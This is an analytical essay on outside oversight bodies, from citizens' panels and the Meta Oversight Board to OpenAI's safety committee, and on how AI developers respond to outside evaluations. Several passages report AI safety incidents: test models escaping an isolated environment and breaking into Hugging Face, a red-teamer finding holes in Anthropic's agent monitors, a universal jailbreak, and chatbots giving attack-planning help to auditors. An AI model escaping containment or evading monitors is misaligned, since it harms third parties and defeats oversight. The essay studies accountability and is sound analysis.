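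Macron's promise was not legally binding. By the time he broke it, the pandemic had emptied the streets and the convention had finished its main work. In December 2020 he said that a text written by 150 citizens wasn't the Bible or the Koran. Choosing the members by lottery had made it hard to pack the panel with his supporters, but it also meant that they had no organisation behind them. A trade union that loses an argument can call a strike, whereas the convention's members could do little more than complain to journalists. The Belgian experiment on minipublics suggests that a government loses some public support when it refuses such a panel, but Macron evidently thought he could withstand that loss.

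### The cyber board and Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board is the closest of these cases to outside review of AI developers, because it investigated companies as well as government agencies. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022 to study major hacking incidents. Its members came from government and the security industry. The board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence or follow its advice.

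In 2023 hackers linked to China used a Microsoft signing key to forge credentials and read email at 22 organisations, including the American commerce secretary's. In April 2024 the board reported that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The board made 25 recommendations, some to Microsoft and others to all cloud providers or to the government.

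One small change came directly from the review. In September 2023 Microsoft had published an explanation that the hackers probably got the key from a file left over from a software crash. It later concluded that it had no evidence of the key in any such file, but left the explanation uncorrected for months. Microsoft corrected it in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would.

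The review's contribution to larger changes is harder to judge. In November 2023, five months before the report, Microsoft had announced a programme to improve its security. In May 2024 it expanded the programme, told staff to put security first and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. In June a House committee questioned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about the report. He accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified and said the company was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it.

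Microsoft would probably have made some of these changes anyway, because hackers had embarrassed it and it had already started. Linking pay to security and making a public commitment on each recommendation look more like responses to the report and the hearing. Smith was speaking to politicians who oversee federal cybersecurity, and the federal government is one of Microsoft's largest customers. The board had no control over federal oversight or purchasing, but its report gave Congress specific questions to ask. Most of the evidence that Microsoft has kept its promises comes from Microsoft.

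The board lost all 15 of its members (Krebs on Security, 2025) less than a year after the report. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting homeland security secretary ended the membership of every advisory committee in the department. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes his memo, which cited "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of China-linked hackers who had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies.

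Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that Senator Ron Wyden called the decision a gift to Chinese spies, while a homeland security official from Trump's first term said that new administrations commonly replace advisers. The memo covered every committee, so it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to stop this investigation, but it still removed the investigators. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who had worked with two of the department's other committees, predicted in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the new committees would tell the administration what it wanted to hear.

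### Taking over the vaccine panel

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines, provided a stronger test of that prediction. The CDC's director can reject its advice. But *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* (Your Local Epidemiologist, 2026) explains that several federal laws tie benefits to the panel's recommendations. Most private health insurers must cover recommended vaccines without charging the patient. The Vaccines for Children programme, which supplies vaccines for about half of American children, buys what the panel puts on its list.

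Once the CDC adopts a vaccine committee's favourable vote, insurers must pay for the vaccine. This automatic effect gives the committee unusually strong leverage. The transport safety board, by contrast, has to persuade someone at every stage to act on its recommendations.

In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the US vaccine advisory panel and chose their replacements. He called the old panel a rubber stamp for industry, although its members had disclosed their conflicts of interest in detail (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). Many of the new members had expressed anti-vaccine views.

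The new members inherited the old panel's legal powers, which gave their opposition to a vaccine as much force as the old panel's support had carried. In September 2025 they voted to stop Vaccines for Children from buying a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox for children under four, who could still get separate injections. In December they stopped recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth, and left the decision to parents and doctors if the mother had tested negative.

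In January 2026 Kennedy's department cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children without consulting even the new panel. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued over his vaccine policy. The government's lawyers argued that the secretary could act without the panel because it was a "purely advisory entity".

On 16 March Judge Brian Murphy temporarily blocked the new schedule, suspended most of the appointments and put the new panel's votes on hold. He ruled that the department couldn't bypass the panel because Congress had written it into so many laws. The Federal Advisory Committee Act also requires such panels to be fairly balanced. He found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. The doctors could sue because the changes would force them to spend extra time counselling patients.

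The federal vaccine panel, ACIP, cancelled its next meeting after a judge blocked changes to it in March. Its members gave conflicting accounts of whether the government had disbanded it (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*, 2026). The administration appealed in May (Techdirt, *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling*, 2026). The ruling is provisional and largely about procedure. Even if it survives, a health secretary could appoint another panel whose members have better credentials and similar opinions.

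Without the lawsuit, the new votes and the shorter schedule would have remained federal policy, but they would still have met resistance. About 30 states, counting the District of Columbia, said they would not follow the new federal advice on childhood vaccines and would rely on the paediatricians' academy, according to Mediafax's *Modificările programului de vaccinare din SUA au fost blocate de instanță*. The main association of health insurers had promised that its members would keep covering the vaccines on the earlier list until the end of 2026. The panel kept its place in federal law, but many of those who had relied on it turned to another adviser.

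Kennedy had more reason to take over this panel than a panel whose opinions had no legal effect. Politicians would likewise have more reason to take over an AI review panel if its approval decided which systems a government could buy. Its designers would need to protect appointments as carefully as they wrote its powers. For the vaccine panel, that protection depended on a rule about balance and an outside group with the money and legal right to enforce it.

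### Seats and influence

Governments rarely replace a whole panel, but they show a milder preference for political allies even in countries known for neutral administration. Forum and Hesstvedt (2025), in *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*, chose Norway because they thought it one of the least likely places to find political appointments. They compared the names of about 15,000 commission members since 1972 with lists of election candidates and office-holders. About a quarter had a party affiliation, although only 5% sat on a commission because they were politicians. The others with an affiliation included people whom governments had appointed as independent experts.

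Forum and Hesstvedt's draft paper finds that a party was 6.8 percentage points more likely to have someone on a commission when in government than when in opposition. This modest advantage was greatest just after a government took office and faded over the next few years. Parties with more seats in parliament also had members on more commissions, whether or not they were in power. When only one party was represented on a commission, it was an opposition party 48% of the time. The paper does not test whether these party members changed what the commissions recommended.

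Norwegian governments have a practical reason to include their opponents on commissions, because they often lack a majority in parliament and a party that helped to write a proposal is more likely to vote for it. In 2003, the government wanted a commission on regional policy to reveal where the parties agreed. Fourteen of the commission's 15 members had party ties, and all seven parties in the study had someone on it. Including them made the commission more representative and also gave it leverage, because the government might need their votes.

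The AIDS activists already had leverage for a similar reason, since researchers needed patients to cooperate. The lottery gave the French citizens' panel legitimacy but no leverage, because Macron needed nothing from them once they had finished their report. The 9/11 families had no seats on the commission, which left them free to criticise it in public, as they did in September 2003 by issuing it a report card.

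Inclusion can also fail to provide either legitimacy or leverage. Kennedy himself picked the vaccine critics who joined the panel, and their influence came from laws that predated their appointment. People who feel excluded have little reason to accept a representative chosen by the official they are trying to influence. Kennedy could say that the old panel had left such critics out, and some parents who distrust vaccines may well have welcomed their inclusion. But Mediafax also reports that parents' trust in the CDC's vaccine information fell to its lowest level since the Covid pandemic began.

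A group outside a panel can sometimes do more by changing the panel's mandate than by joining it. During budget negotiations in 2025, Norway's Green Party fought over whether a new commission on the future of the economy would have to examine oil investment and climate change. Forum and Hesstvedt write that the dispute almost brought down the government. The Greens agreed to support the budget only after the government promised to change the commission's mandate.

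## Panels appointed by technology companies

A company that sets up an advisory panel writes the mandate, chooses the first members, pays them and can usually close the panel when it likes. It rarely has to bargain over the mandate, unlike Norway's government, which had to bargain with the Greens. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave up part of that control when it created the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its decisions about what people may post.

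### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta launched the Oversight Board in 2019, after several public crises. Users who have lost an appeal to Meta can take their case to the board, and Meta can refer cases of its own. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down, unless doing so would break the law. The board may also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta can refuse these recommendations but must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days.

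In a Cambodian case, Meta's Oversight Board used both its power to issue binding rulings and its power to make recommendations. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, and Meta left it up. The board ordered Meta in June to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him. Suspending a prime minister risked a quarrel with his government, whereas removing one video had little consequence for Meta.

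Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of the board, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable rate for advice Meta can refuse, but the board is judging its own success, as the National Transportation Safety Board does. It also counts partial adoption, which can make a large difference to the rate, as it did for the French climate convention.

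The rate also leaves out decisions that Meta makes without consulting the board. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the changes as hasty, but it could make binding decisions only about posts. A company can therefore adopt three-quarters of a panel's recommendations and still make its largest policy decisions alone.

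Yoshino and Lemos want AI developers to set up similar bodies before a disaster forces them to. They recommend, at a minimum:

- funding that the company cannot withdraw
- fixed, staggered terms for members, whom the company could remove only for cause
- members from around the world
- published decisions with reasons
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change, and a duty to act
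- a clear line between binding decisions and recommendations, with a public response from the company to both.

They also want standards that the company can't change whenever it finds them inconvenient. The Oversight Board relies partly on international human rights law for such standards.

Much of this design protects the reviewers' independence, and the fate of the American vaccine panel suggests that independence is worth protecting. The reviewers' power would depend on which of their decisions were binding. A developer could easily let an outside body decide whether it had wrongly banned a customer. Letting that body block a release would be a far greater concession, because the developer could lose months of sales to a rival. Yoshino and Lemos concede that moderating posts is different from governing AI, but argue that both involve restraining a powerful private company. That is true,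 but the company would not find the restraint equally easy to accept in both cases.

The board can also be slow: it took nearly six months to rule on Hun Sen's video, although Yoshino and Lemos favour self-governance partly because legislation is slow. The board has a faster procedure for urgent cases, and a body reviewing AI releases would need to use one like it routinely.

### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

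In March 2019 Google named eight people to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. James was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council after nine days, before it had given any advice, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

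Google may have hoped that a conservative member would make the council more acceptable in Washington, but her appointment turned many of the people who build Google's products against the council. Google needed their work, even though they had no formal say over the council.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, got further with its ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was unreliable, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. That May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive then announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools.

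Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. The company later set up a different advisory council. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, because the board's vote alone had not stopped Axon, but the plan also drew heavy public criticism. The members who left could not threaten to resign again, which is the drawback of exit that Hirschman described.

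The two Axon decisions fit the implementation rule, B + pL ≥ C. Unreliable face recognition would have been a poor product, so Axon gave up little by following the advice. Its chief executive wanted the drone project, and he followed the advice against it only after the announcement had begun to damage the company's reputation.

### OpenAI's well-being council

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of experts on psychology, psychiatry and young people's use of technology. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company said the council would advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. It added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI had already consulted many of the members informally. It credited individual members with helping it choose which parental controls to build first and shaping the tone of messages to parents whose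 child might be in distress.

Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would let adults have erotic conversations. He had not warned his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The company planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then postponed it until early 2026.

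OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get past the age checks. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The Journal reported that OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

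In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode without setting a new date. It said it wanted to work on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay, but that it still planned to release the feature. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely and wanted to see long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to go ahead.

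The advisers might seem to have won, but they weren't the only obstacle:

- **Age checks.** OpenAI's system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so the error could have exposed around 12 million of them.
- **Illegal content.** Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).
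- **Employees.** Some warned about compulsive use and the loss of real relationships. Others doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission.
- **Investors.** Some asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

The best evidence for the council's influence is that the reason OpenAI gave in late March involved emotional attachment, one of the advisers' main worries. But employees had raised similar concerns, and a company would rather attribute a delay to waiting for research than to unimpressed investors. The Journal's story about the vote came after the first postponement, so publicity about the vote can't have caused that delay, though it may have contributed to the longer one.

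The council's advisers more likely strengthened the case against adult mode than decided it. The technical faults and the investors' doubts would probably have stopped the launch without the council, and the January vote apparently would not have stopped it if the age checks had worked and investors had been keen. This judgement depends on newspaper accounts of private meetings, and people who opposed the product had a reason to tell journalists that everyone else did too.

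OpenAI had no duty to publish the council's advice or explain why it disagreed, and the public learned of the vote only through the press. A duty to respond would have required the company to defend its plan in January, when it still intended to proceed.

### A commission's advice and the attorneys general's terms

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed separating the two, so that the business would run OpenAI and the nonprofit would fund causes such as health care and education.

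In April 2025 OpenAI convened a Nonprofit Commission to advise it on philanthropy. The members, who included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, toured communities in California and asked for comments online. They avoided all contact with Altman to protect their independence. Their recommendations were not binding. As Newsday reported, they called for the nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI and immediately receive significant resources. They also proposed a rapid response fund to ease economic strain, and a rule that a human must always lead the nonprofit.

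In a statement replying to the commission, OpenAI's board thanked it for its work and said that community leaders and frontline workers had provided "valuable input". The board did not accept or reject any of the recommendations in that statement.

Some of what the commission wanted happened. The nonprofit stayed in control, at least formally, but OpenAI had announced that change of plan in May, two months before the commission reported. The nonprofit's resources also grew. It granted $7.6 million in 2024, and in March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The money came from its stake in the restructured business. That stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. OpenAI negotiated the terms of the restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can go to court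 if a charity misuses its assets.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to let its restructuring proceed. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt if OpenAI did not convert to a more ordinary company. A long court fight could therefore have been very expensive. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024 and hired her own financial adviser. She and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to drop the plan for a separate nonprofit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

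On 28 October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware announced that they would not object to OpenAI's revised plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had secured concessions after a year and a half of investigation and extensive negotiations (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, California Department of Justice, 2025). Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and compared the result with both the old structure and OpenAI's first proposal.

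| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes | No | It controls safety and security decisions and appoints the directors |
| Must most of the business's directors be independent? | Yes | No | Yes |
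| Does the nonprofit govern artificial general intelligence once OpenAI builds it? | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |

The attorneys general won back some of what OpenAI had proposed to give up, rather than adding protections to the old structure. Perhaps the most important concession they won concerned the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. The committee can demand safety measures and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the board of the business. The committee existed before the restructuring. The nonprofit would have lost the committee's powers under the December 2024 proposal, but the agreement required them to remain consistent with earlier practice.

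Comparing the commission with the attorneys general doesn't isolate the effect of leverage, because OpenAI had asked the commission about philanthropy, while the attorneys general were examining the company's whole structure. Still, both addressed who should control OpenAI, and the company changed its plan in response to the officials who could take it to court. Public pressure helped the attorneys general, as former employees and advocacy groups had written open letters urging them to intervene. Not For Private Gain was one of these campaigns, so when it praised the concessions, it was partly praising its own work.

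### The agreement in practice

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed each commitment using public information.

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The safety committee may halt releases; the nonprofit appoints the business's directors |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The safety committee has a contractual right of approval; OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
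| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions; the business gives the nonprofit enough staff and resources |
| Undecided or unclear | 3 | OpenAI publishes an annual report on its mission; a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board |

The critics did not declare any commitment broken outright. But "presumed compliant" mostly means they saw no sign of a breach, which is weak evidence of compliance when the contracts and meetings are private.

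The best evidence that the safety committee has power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had formally requested two model delays, that its requests for more information had caused others, and that nobody had pushed back. These delays suggest that a body with decision rights can slow releases without a public fight. OpenAI has not said which models were delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee stopped a serious danger or briefly held up a release over missing paperwork.

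The committee's members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public evidence that it has dedicated staff. They were also concerned about the members' incentives. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and the nonprofit receives additional shares if the business's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. The committee might therefore have a reason to favour faster releases, although the extra money would go to charity, not the members.

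A power to stop releases also applied too late to prevent OpenAI's most serious incident of the year, which happened during testing. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed testing three days later.

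The committee's mandate covers both the development and release of models, so it could have examined how OpenAI ran these tests. The critics did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs, and if nobody had, its authority was of little use. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

The agreement gave OpenAI until late October to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign's review of the agreement's first year, points out that this made only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors independent of the business's board. The campaign suspects that OpenAI chose him for publicity after the Hugging Face attack. Even so, a company that wanted a quiet committee would be unlikely to choose him. When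 he joined the board and its safety committee, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results that they can verify. Outsiders cannot yet judge the committee this way because its decisions are unpublished.

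The company's leaders describe the division of work differently from the critics. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so he may not have meant to deny its power over releases. But if the nonprofit leaves safety to the business, it will find it hard to check the business's work.

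Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working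 with Bonta's office.

The allegations remain unproven. Bonta brought them under laws against public nuisances and deceptive business practices, which apply to companies generally, so he did not need the 2025 agreement to sue. The agreement did give his office a right to regular meetings with OpenAI's senior executives, which most outside reviewers lack.

### Advisers inside OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of employees, examines a model before it reaches the safety committee. The group reviews a staff report on what the model can do and judges whether it has crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. It then reviews a staff report on the planned safeguards and judges whether they are enough. It sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them.

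Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the safety policies of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee, far above the next-best score of 25%. OpenAI got only 50% for the ability to challenge management, because its policy also lets leaders decide without the committee's participation. That was still the joint-highest score, and seven companies got 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written rather than what they did, so the scores don't show whether managers follow a committee's advice.

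Employees who advise their own company see more than outsiders and can raise a problem long before a release. However, they depend on the people they advise for their pay and promotion. Their role is also insecure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, sets out the responsibilities of its internal advisory group. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that the new framework does not assign the group those responsibilities, although California can penalise OpenAI for breaking it. The company could apparently bypass its advisers without that penalty.

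### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic relies less on committees of advisers. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for having an advisory committee but 75% for having an executive in charge of risk. That executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves training and release decisions. Anthropic's most unusual safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust's appointees now hold a majority on Anthropic's board.

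Choosing directors is a stronger power than giving advice, because directors can replace the chief executive, but it is less direct. If an outside tester found a dangerous flaw two weeks before a release, the trust could not order a delay itself. It would have to rely on the directors it had already chosen, who might not know about the flaw.

Yoshino and Lemos call Anthropic's trust innovative but complain that it works in "near-total opacity". Its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve for only one year at a time, and shareholders have little-understood powers to override it. The one-year terms are less worrying than they sound, because the trustees elect their own successors. The secrecy is a more serious problem, because outsiders can see who sits on the company's board but not whether the trust has ever used its power to make the company safer.

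Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already conceded part of this in the essay to which Yoshino and Lemos were responding. He offered the trust as an example of accountability but wrote that the industry should explore mechanisms that "go further". Anthropic described the override in 2023 as a failsafe for correcting mistakes in an untested design, and said that it would require a large majority of shareholders. That is a reasonable precaution for the company, but it also means that investors could remove the trust's powers after an expensive disagreement about safety. Outsiders can't properly judge that risk while the governing agreement remains secret.

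## How developers have responded to outside evaluations

Evaluators publish many of their reports, so outsiders know more about what they have told developers than about what Anthropic's trustees have done. Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed such reports and looked for signs that developers had acted on them. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published their study on 18 November 2026.

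### Searching for responses

Casper's team identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Not every finding calls for a fix, since evaluators may find that a safeguard held or that a new model is no better at chemistry than the last one.

To count as adverse, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks. The team classified 211 findings as adverse. Developers have little basis for objecting to a standard they wrote, but it also limits the count to harms they chose to write about. A finding about unfair treatment of job applicants, for example, might not qualify.

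The researchers then looked for responses to the 179 findings that met their predefined criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The mitigation also had to be proportionate to the risk and explicitly credited to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings (86.0%).

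They also checked whether policymakers had used the findings.

| What the researchers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate and credited response | 25 | 14% of 179 |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of 211 |
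| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 | 0.5% of 211 |

### What a missing response means

The study concludes only that there is limited public evidence of developers responding consistently, in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. It does not show that developers ignored 86% of serious warnings.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a certain style of question gets around a model's safeguards. The next month, the developer retrains the model and announces "improved resistance to misuse". Under the study's definition, this retraining does not count as a response, though it would have if the announcement had described the fix and credited the evaluator.

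Developers may have reasons to leave out such details. A precise description of a fix can help attackers look for a way around it, and crediting an outsider means admitting that the company's own staff missed something. Sloppy reporting may be just as common a cause. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. A company that doesn't describe an evaluation properly is unlikely to explain which safeguard resulted from it.

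Some exchanges between evaluators and developers never become public. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had evaluated more than 30 models when it wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies. If a developer fixed a privately reported flaw before launch, the study might miss both the flaw and the fix. Developers may also have left serious privately reported flaws unfixed, so including private findings would not necessarily make the companies look better.

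If developers fixed none of the problems in the 154 cases, they acted on 14% of the 179 findings. If they quietly fixed half, they acted on 102 findings, or 57%. The true figure is probably above 14%, because developers have their own reasons to repair dangerous flaws and the study is strict about what counts as a response. The public record doesn't show how much higher it is.

The criteria also involve judgement, since researchers can disagree about whether a hazard is credible or a partial fix is proportionate. Some findings may have needed no new response, for instance because the developer had already withdrawn the model. Findings published in August 2026 had at most about three and a half months to receive a response before the study came out. Still, modest changes to the coding would leave most findings without an adequate response. If a second team decided that 30 of the 154 had received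 one after all, 69% of all 179 findings would still lack one.

Casper has also argued for giving evaluators more access in two co-written papers, so he is not neutral about that remedy. But the study covers published reports and public responses, which sceptics can check themselves.

### What the count shows about leverage

Almost none of these evaluators had any leverage over developers beyond publicity. The study is therefore a useful record of what happens without stronger leverage, but it provides little evidence of what such leverage would add, because it has no comparable group of findings backed by a regulator or a duty to respond.

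The Belfer Center study compares the accountability structures around AI evaluators with those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and draws on those industries for the formal mechanisms it proposes. The comparison can't show how many more AI flaws developers would fix under the same rules. The 14% also can't be fairly compared with the National Transportation Safety Board's 82%. The board counts recommendations it has closed as acceptable, sometimes after years of correspondence, while Casper's team counted credited responses to findings, many of which may not have come with a recommendation.

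A duty to respond would raise the 14% figure even if it led to no extra repairs. Developers would have to write down what they had done about each finding, so the record would include fixes they now make without announcing them. This would help outsiders tell those fixes from refusals. But showing that the duty had changed developers' conduct would require checking the repairs as well as the replies.

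The policy figures are more informative about why developers might feel free to refuse. An evaluator's report could work as the kind of fire alarm McCubbins and Schwartz described, but only one of the 211 adverse findings led to binding action. In the earlier invented example of the implementation rule, B + pL ≥ C, a 30% chance of losing 200 persuaded a developer to withhold a feature. With a one-in-211 chance, the expected loss would fall from 60 to less than 1. The real chance of a penalty for ignoring an evaluator is unknown and may have risen since California sued OpenAI, but developers had little reason to fear one over these three and a half years.

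### Fixes after outside tests

The clearest account of a developer responding to outside reviewers comes from OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify. Before releasing it, OpenAI's staff retrained it for biological and cyber attacks to learn how dangerous someone else could make it. They then asked outside assessors to review the methods and results rather than test the model themselves, because few organisations had the resources to repeat the work.

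OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several weeks of exchanges in which the assessors made structured recommendations. OpenAI changed its retraining process as a result. It published a record of the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The law requires the transport secretary to respond to the transport safety board's recommendations in much the same way, but OpenAI did so voluntarily.

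The recommendations were about how to test the model, and OpenAI was already testing it. DellaVigna and colleagues similarly found that American cities were much more willing to improve an existing letter than to start sending a new one. The assessors were not asking OpenAI to give up the release, so the case doesn't show how the company would have answered such a request.

A second case involves METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In March 2026 one of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. METR (2026) reported that he found several new vulnerabilities and that some had since been patched. None of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's confirmation is better evidence of the repairs than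 a company's word alone, though it covers only some of the vulnerabilities.

In both cases the developer had invited the reviewers and helped them do their work, which supports the view that evidence and trust can bring about changes. Both changes also seem easy to make compared with postponing a launch. C in the implementation rule was low, so it isn't surprising that the developers acted without a threat.

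Sometimes an evaluator finds a flaw but cannot confirm that the developer has fixed it. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied for the test. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not then properly test the final configuration of the safeguards, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that they worked.

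### A test without an invitation

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without asking permission, by posing as ordinary users. They sought help planning a bombing from two of the chatbots and an attack on the electrical grid from the other two. They met some resistance from all four but got usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

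All four developers sent GAO written responses. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) summarises what they said:

- Anthropic described protections it had added after the tests, and questioned whether its chatbot had given the investigators more help than an ordinary internet search.
- Google said that the tests involved earlier models and pointed to continuing improvements.
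- SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that it had strengthened its safety measures since the tests.
- OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said that it generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. GAO did not verify this independently.

These replies show how hard it is to tell whether a test led to a fix. Developers update their products constantly, so a safeguard added after a test may have nothing to do with it. During GAO's work, two of the companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether that was a safety measure or an error.

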